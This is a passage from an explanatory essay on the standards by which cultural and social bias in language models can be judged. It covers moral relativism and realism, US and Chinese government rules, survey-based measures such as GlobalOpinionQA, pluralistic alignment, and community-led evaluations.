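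The relativist is right that critics learned their standards somewhere. But people also learned arithmetic from their culture, and a wrong sum is still wrong where everyone accepts it. The origin of a standard can't settle whether morality resembles arithmetic in this respect. Relativism also doesn't require anyone to keep quiet. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that a popular version contradicts itself. Its supporters claim that "right" only ever means right for a particular society, then conclude that it is wrong for everyone to interfere with other societies.

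Critics can also appeal to harm. Losing his place in the nursing school harms Hogan whatever the town thinks of men who nurse, and he would say so himself. In an American experiment that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe, researchers answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The harm to the other applicants is clear without an elaborate theory. The appeal to harm is weaker when people disagree about whether something is a harm, as they might about a picture of a nurse, or when preventing one harm causes another.

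A culture's own standards often supply enough grounds for criticism. Blodgett and colleagues report an experiment in which people labelled posts as offensive or not. When the researchers first told them about possible differences in dialect, they were significantly less likely to label posts in African-American English as offensive. They already believed that dialect alone doesn't make a post offensive, but had failed to apply that belief. The court that ruled for Hogan likewise relied on a promise of equal protection that had been in the American constitution since 1868. People can't dismiss this kind of criticism as foreign. It doesn't work against a prejudice that is consistent with everything else people in the culture believe, but such complete consistency is rare.

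Other critics base their case on unequal power. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, define gender-biased language as language that creates or reinforces inequitable power relations. They discuss an archive's description of Dr Susan Binnie Anderson, a mother of two who twice tried to return to medicine full-time, "but this just wasn't to be". A program that searches for offensive words would not flag this sentence because it contains no insult, yet it presents as fate something that employers and customs may have caused. Havens and colleagues accept that some readers will find no bias in it.

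Power also explains why similar gender imbalances can deserve different reactions. Danks and London note that women held 7.8% of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% in speech and language pathology. Both figures are far from half, but workplaces have a history of discriminating against women and not against men, so the first is better evidence of unfairness. Men who want to be speech therapists may still have a real complaint, because power varies with the setting. A man who belongs to the stronger group in most workplaces may have little power over an admissions office. The argument also assumes that unequal power is wrong unless someone can justify it, an assumption many societies have rejected.

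Moral realists hold that some things are wrong whatever anybody thinks. On this view the town is mistaken about male nurses, just as it could be mistaken about a medicine. Kelly's account fits this position, because he counts objectionable biases as departures from objective norms. Realism is the most direct answer to relativism, and it allows for a whole culture to improve. But it doesn't establish which norms are objective. Kelly stresses that our views about who is biased on a subject depend on what we already believe about it. People on opposite sides of a question tend to see each other as biased, and the reviewer adds that both may have equal reason to.

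A critic of a model usually doesn't need to settle whether realism is true. Developers, users and the people a system affects nearly always share enough values to recognise a lost interview as a harm, and to ask for a justification that doesn't simply repeat the stereotype. Realism matters most when the victims approve of how others treat them, and few complaints about models are of that kind.

### Two official standards

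Governments have begun to set reference standards. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and guidance for federal agencies followed in December. The order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers were not to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users asked for them or could readily see them. The order applied only to federal purchases.

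One of the order's complaints was that an image generator had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. This is a good example of a specific charge, because the standard is the historical record and the harm is that users get a false picture of the past. The likely cause was an attempt to avoid drawing white men by default, so the case also supports Jones's point that fixing one fault can produce another.

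The demand for neutrality is harder to assess. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the associated concepts. A model asked why so few nurses are men might mention free choice, pay, discrimination or unconscious bias. Evidence can help decide between these explanations, but ruling one of them ideological in advance is a political judgement. Another administration could exclude different concepts and also call the result neutral.

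China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes harmony, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. They ban content that incites people to undermine the state, and they also require providers to prevent discrimination by sex, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics. The measures don't claim to be neutral, and by their standard a model that repeats foreign criticism of the Communist Party is biased.

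A government's standard isn't the same as a culture's, which is a problem for a relativist who might accept the Chinese rule for China and the American one for America. People can also use a government's standard to criticize the officials who set it. Chinese citizens could object, for instance, that a model that conceals an official's crimes does nothing for equality or the rule of law, though how safely they can say so depends on who holds power. The concealment also harms people who need the information, whatever values they hold.

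Both governments could judge a model neutral simply because it agreed with them, as we would expect from Kelly's point about attributions of bias. The American order's more workable idea was to let developers comply by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations. Users can then see which standard the developer was aiming for and criticise it as well as the answers, though disclosure doesn't make the model neutral.

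## How can cultural bias be measured without a neutral standard?

Most studies of cultural bias compare a model's answers with a population's answers to the same survey questions. No population is a neutral standard, so researchers have to choose which population to use, and their choice can change the size and direction of the measured bias.

Suppose researchers survey people in two countries on whether ageing parents should live with their grown-up children. In country A, 80% answer yes. In country B, which has three times as many people, 30% do. A model given the same question many times answers yes 60% of the time.

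| Reference population | People who say yes (%) | Model's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | −20 |
| Country B | 30 | +30 |
| Average of the two countries | 55 | +5 |
| Average of all their people | 42.5 | +17.5 |

The last average is (80 + 3 × 30) / 4. The model's rate of yes answers is too low by country A's standard and too high by the other three. All four calculations are correct, but they suit different purposes. A care service in country A needs the first. An international body in which each country has one vote might prefer the average of countries, which gives a person in A three times the weight of a person in B. A developer who wants the model to look unbiased could also choose that average because it gives the smallest gap, even though the model differs from each country by at least 20 points.

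### Thousands of questions, one score

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, made such comparisons on a large scale. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from international polls by the Pew Research Center, and called the collection GlobalOpinionQA. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each option and the share of people in each country who chose it. They then computed

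similarity = 1 − √(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)),

where *p* is the model's probability for an option, *q* is the share of people who chose it, *m* is halfway between the two, and the sums run over all the options. The square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is 1 if the two sets of numbers are identical and 0 if the model and the people have no option in common. In the example about parents, the model scores 0.81 for country A, 0.74 for country B, 0.96 for the average of countries and 0.85 for the average of people.

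This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country chooses "agree strongly", a model scores 0 whether it always chooses "agree" or always chooses "disagree strongly". The measure also penalises certainty. A model that always says yes to the question about parents matches the majority answer in country A but scores only 0.67 for A, less than the undecided model scored for B.

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, now long out of date. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But on whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it differed widely even from Americans. It gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

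Averaging hides differences within countries and between topics. The share of a country's people who give each answer doesn't show which groups disagree. If 60% of a country says yes, the split may be the same in every village, or the north may say yes and the south no, in which case a model that says yes 60% of the time resembles neither region. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method hides such differences. The overall score also averages over questions, so a model can do well on trade and badly on religion without the total showing it. About 86% of the questions came from Pew, so the total depends heavily on what Pew chose to ask.

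The choice of distance measure can reverse a ranking even when the population and the questions stay the same. This happened when Libovický compared his four small models with Americans. He computed both the mean squared difference between average answers and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares how the answers are spread over the options. On both measures, a lower number means a closer match.

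| Model | Mean squared difference | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 | 0.059 | 1.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.062 | 1.13 |
| EuroLLM | 0.125 | 0.97 |

Mistral ranks first on both measures, but the other three models all change rank between them. Llama 3's answers are close to the American average, but they are distributed very differently from Americans' answers.

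### Three aims for one model

Matching a population is only one thing people might want from a model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can serve people with different values.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A *steerable* model answers faithfully from a given perspective, such as a religion or a political school, when someone asks it to. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

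P(model gives answer *y*) = P(a member of the population gives answer *y*).

Three imaginary models show how these aims come apart on the question about ageing parents.

| What the model does | Gives the range of answers | Can be steered | Matches country A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explains both views and takes neither side | Yes | No | No |
| Says yes in 80% of conversations and no in 20%, whatever the instructions | No | No | Yes |
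| Gives the majority answer of whichever country the user names | No | Yes | No |

The second model matches country A perfectly, but each user hears only one side. A family asking for advice would probably be better off with the first model, while a company testing a questionnaire before sending it out would want the second.

Anthropic's 2023 model behaved somewhat like the third. When Durmus and colleagues asked it to answer as someone from Russia, its answers across the whole collection became most similar to those of Russians. But on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "acceptable" 0.5%, while about 31% of Russians chose the first and 42% the second. The prompt had moved the model towards one recognisable Russian opinion, but the model gave that opinion far more weight than it has among Russians. *Cultural Misalignment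 in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem from earlier research, in which models could accurately state how a group's opinions divide but often failed to reproduce that division when they answered as individual members.

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that post-training makes models worse at matching populations, so they compared several models before and after it on questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The distance between Google's Gemma-7B and Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and its distance from Japanese people rose from 0.33 to 0.51. Americans and Japanese people are only 0.26 apart. The distances also rose for nearly all the other models. But post-training had also concentrated the models' probabilities on fewer answers, which increases the measured distance. The increase therefore doesn't show that Gemma adopted another culture's opinions, since it may only have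 given more probability to the answers it already favoured.

Each aim requires a judgment that can't be settled mathematically. For the first, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and accepting too many gives weak views the same standing as strong ones. For the second, someone has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. For the third, Sorensen and colleagues leave open who the target population of a general chatbot would be. They also doubt that one model can always meet all three aims. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover the range of views, but covering that range wouldn't make the model's answers match any country's.

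### What a questionnaire leaves out

Other critics think better statistics won't help much, because survey scores rest on a poor idea of culture. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that testing cultural alignment by comparing a model with survey results goes "astray", whatever the scores.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. The most common, reported in 40% of the papers, was covering too few cultures. Papers also reported that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group (28%) and that a fixed set of questions couldn't follow a culture as it changes (12%). Nationality was used to mark the boundaries of a culture in 36% of the papers.

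Zhou and colleagues trace these problems to treating culture as a collection of facts, when people make and remake it as they interact. They cite an exchange between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. One asks in Spanish what the other is looking at, and the other tells her not to bother with Spanish because she isn't very good at it. The girls are arguing over who is properly Mexican, and their argument strengthens the idea that this depends on speaking Spanish. A survey could record how many students speak Spanish but would miss how they use it in exchanges like this one.

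Zhou and colleagues also object to collecting cultural facts from what people write online. Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", but this habit is different from the knowledge that Midwesterners say it. People elsewhere can have that knowledge, and it may outlast the habit. A dataset of statements such as "in this group, people believe that" contains only what writers have noticed and chosen to comment on. They conclude that a model can learn only stereotypes from such a dataset, in the linguist's sense of associations that people talk about, some of which are accurate.

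This objection applies less to surveys, in which people report their own views, but it may apply to a model's impersonations. When Anthropic's model gave its severe answer as a Russian, it cited traditional family values and Orthodox morality, which sounds more like a description of Russians than the mixed answers Russians gave.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, localization, which means adapting a particular product to a particular audience. The makers of a healthcare chatbot might find that patients' medical knowledge matters more than their nationality. Localization still requires a standard, but it makes developers specify whom the product is for and what it should do for them.

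In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) uses "softmaxing" to describe how models replace varied expressions with the most common ones, and warns against confusing what is statistically probable with what is culturally appropriate. The term comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. The metaphor describes the result well but is slightly inaccurate about the mechanism. If one phrase scores 2 and another scores 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the rarer phrase still appears in about a quarter of samples. It disappears when the model is set to always select the top phrase, or when post-training lowers its score.

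Mwesigwa wants researchers to ask "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" A user's background may matter a great deal for a question about a funeral but not for one about a spreadsheet. A test with the same fifty questions for everyone can't show whether a model distinguishes such cases. He also draws on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that people from different cultures could not communicate without some universals, such as the ability to reason from examples and a degree of impartial concern for others. If Wiredu was right, people can criticise a model across cultures without finding a neutral culture to judge from. Mwesigwa's paper is short and conceptual, and he doesn't turn either idea into a test.

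### Asking the people in the picture

One alternative is to let members of a community set the standard. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, borrowing the term "thick" from Ryle and Geertz. They worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, and deliberately left "good representation" undefined. Participants wrote prompts about their own surroundings, commented alone on the images a model produced, and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours.

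They found five kinds of judgement in the comments:

- Incorrectness: the model got Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower wrong.
- Missingness: pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches.
- Specificity: a sari looked northern Indian and not Marathi.
- Coherence: women at a press club wore jewellery, though women go there to protest.
- Connotation: every Pakistani man had a beard, which suggested a Western stereotype.

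An automatic check could assess the tower, but judging the press club takes someone who knows what people do there. Participants often couldn't explain such judgements except by saying that a picture had a certain "vibe".

Participants also disagreed. Some wanted modern Pakistani women in the pictures, to counter the idea that the country is backward. Another thought pictures should show the culture, not "a small minority of women". One man predicted that ambassadors would want the country to look its best, but he and others wanted stray cats and electricity poles. A Kashmiri woman pointed out that adding women in hijabs, which might count as diversity elsewhere, only repeated the majority where she lives. The workshops therefore showed disagreements that an average rating would have hidden, but didn't produce one South Asian standard to replace the Western one.

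Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that institutions rely on thin measures because only standardised numbers could be collected from millions of people. They propose that language models could now help write and process thick descriptions on that scale. This has a drawback for measuring bias, because a model that overlooks the joke in a picture may also overlook it when describing the picture.

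*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports an attempt to score images at scale by the standards of the communities they depict. The researchers worked with organisations of people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Each organisation had already built a library of 400 photographs showing its members as they wished to appear. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, because many people in Kenya think that educating blind people is pointless. The researchers used descriptions from each library to generate about 300 images, which one designated community leader rated from 1 to 5. A model trained on those ratings predicted new ones significantly better than the usual automatic measures did.

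Relying on a single rater was deliberate, because the leaders had first worked out a common position with their members. But the trained scorer's output doesn't show how many members objected to that position, so it hides disagreement much as a national average does. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design that preserves more disagreement. Members of five African communities each judged 40 AI-generated stories about their own community, then discussed their judgements in three focus groups per community.

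Community members can also catch failures that quizzes miss. In *TALES* (2025), people from across India examined stories that models had written about their cultures. Models that could answer a separate question about a custom often failed to use that knowledge in a story. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) points out that accuracy is not enough, because even when a model can describe an object fully, the object's community still has to choose which depictions it wants.

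### The moral of the story

Two recent proposals replace survey questions with interpretation. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) ask what lesson people draw from a story. In one of Aesop's fables, for example, an ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper that hasn't worked. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share.

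Wu and Piper took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one for each of 14 language-country pairs, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people read each of the 196 texts and each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the reader's country. Wu and Piper then compared embeddings of the morals by cosine similarity.

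The story morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote were more similar to people's morals than people's were to one another's. This can happen if a model produces something like an average. For example, if two people answer 2 and 8, an answer of 5 is 3 away from each of them, although they are 6 apart. The models' morals also varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its moral in 12 of the 14 languages.

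Wu and Piper describe this as cultural flattening, but their data more clearly show that the models lacked the variety found among human readers in general. Two people who wrote in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and writing in the same language raised it by only 0.011, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Nearly all the variation among people was therefore between individuals. It is harder to tell whether the models also lacked the variety of 14 cultures, because there was so little variation between cultures to reproduce.

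How well the models do also depends on the standard. In a separate survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition, even when the human morals came from people in their own country. When choosing between two human morals, they slightly favoured the one from their own culture. GPT-4o did better than people on readers' preferences but worse at matching the range of human readings, because it gave too many morals about security and benevolence and too few about power or pleasure. Both models are old, and newer ones might give different results.

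### Judging the support for a reading

*From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need a correct answer or a target population. It starts from the fact that literary scholars can reject an interpretation and still recognise that it is well argued.

One example is Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", and then describes ordinary streets. Readers can connect the image of heaven with her failing health and approaching death, or find gentle comedy in the thought of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. A model could defend either reading, or both.

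Hershcovich and colleagues would have experts judge three things separately: whether the answer contains errors, such as an invented quotation; how well the evidence and context support its reading, and whether it deals with alternatives; and how plausible each expert finds the reading. They would record every expert's assessment and reasons instead of the majority's verdict. Experts would also challenge the model, which should change its reading when given a good reason but not when merely asked to agree.

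This proposal has no results yet. It depends on scholars agreeing about how well a reading is supported even when they disagree about the reading, and Hershcovich and colleagues say researchers still have to test this. They also concede that communities of scholars have conventions that can exclude other voices, so the standard is no more neutral than a survey. Its advantage is that experts have to give reasons, which other people can dispute. The method works best for answers that come with reasons, and would do little to detect a screening program that rejects male nurses without explanation.

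### What a bias report should state

All of these methods require choosing a standard, but a report can state which one was used. For example, a Malaysian clinic might want to know whether a chatbot is biased when it advises families about ageing parents.

| The report states | For example |
|---|---|
| Standard | Replies cover every arrangement that families in the clinic's care consider acceptable |
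| Population | Malay, Chinese and Indian families who use the clinic, with separate results for each |
| Task | Replies to 200 questions that families have asked, in the languages they used |
| Harm | Families who want to care for a parent at home don't hear about the help available |
| Variation | The range of results over thirty wordings of each question, and the number of refusals |
| Judges | Twelve family carers and four nurses, with their disagreements |

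Bias is a departure from a standard, so the standard has to be chosen first. Here the standard is Sorensen and colleagues' first aim, so a poor match with Malaysian survey averages would not count against the chatbot. If the clinic wanted to use a group's typical answer instead, a consensus analysis could first check whether the group has one.

A national label isn't enough to describe the population. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends reporting who wrote the test material, which variety of a language it uses, how it was translated, and whether it includes minorities. The task should be as close as possible to what the chatbot will do, since a model can pass a quiz on a custom and still get the custom wrong in a story. Stating the harm a gap could cause shows readers why it matters.

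Studies should report how much a model's answers vary alongside the main result, because Nguyen and Ahmad found that noise in a model's survey answers is often larger than the differences between models. The choice of judges also affects the result, since nurses may approve of a reply that carers find cold. *Back to the Communities* (2025) has evaluators begin by describing their own position, so that readers can take it into account.

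A report like this costs more to produce than a single score, and it can't rank fifty models on one scale. Its results also apply only to the group tested. If the clinic's owners opened a branch in Indonesia, they would have to repeat the test with families there.
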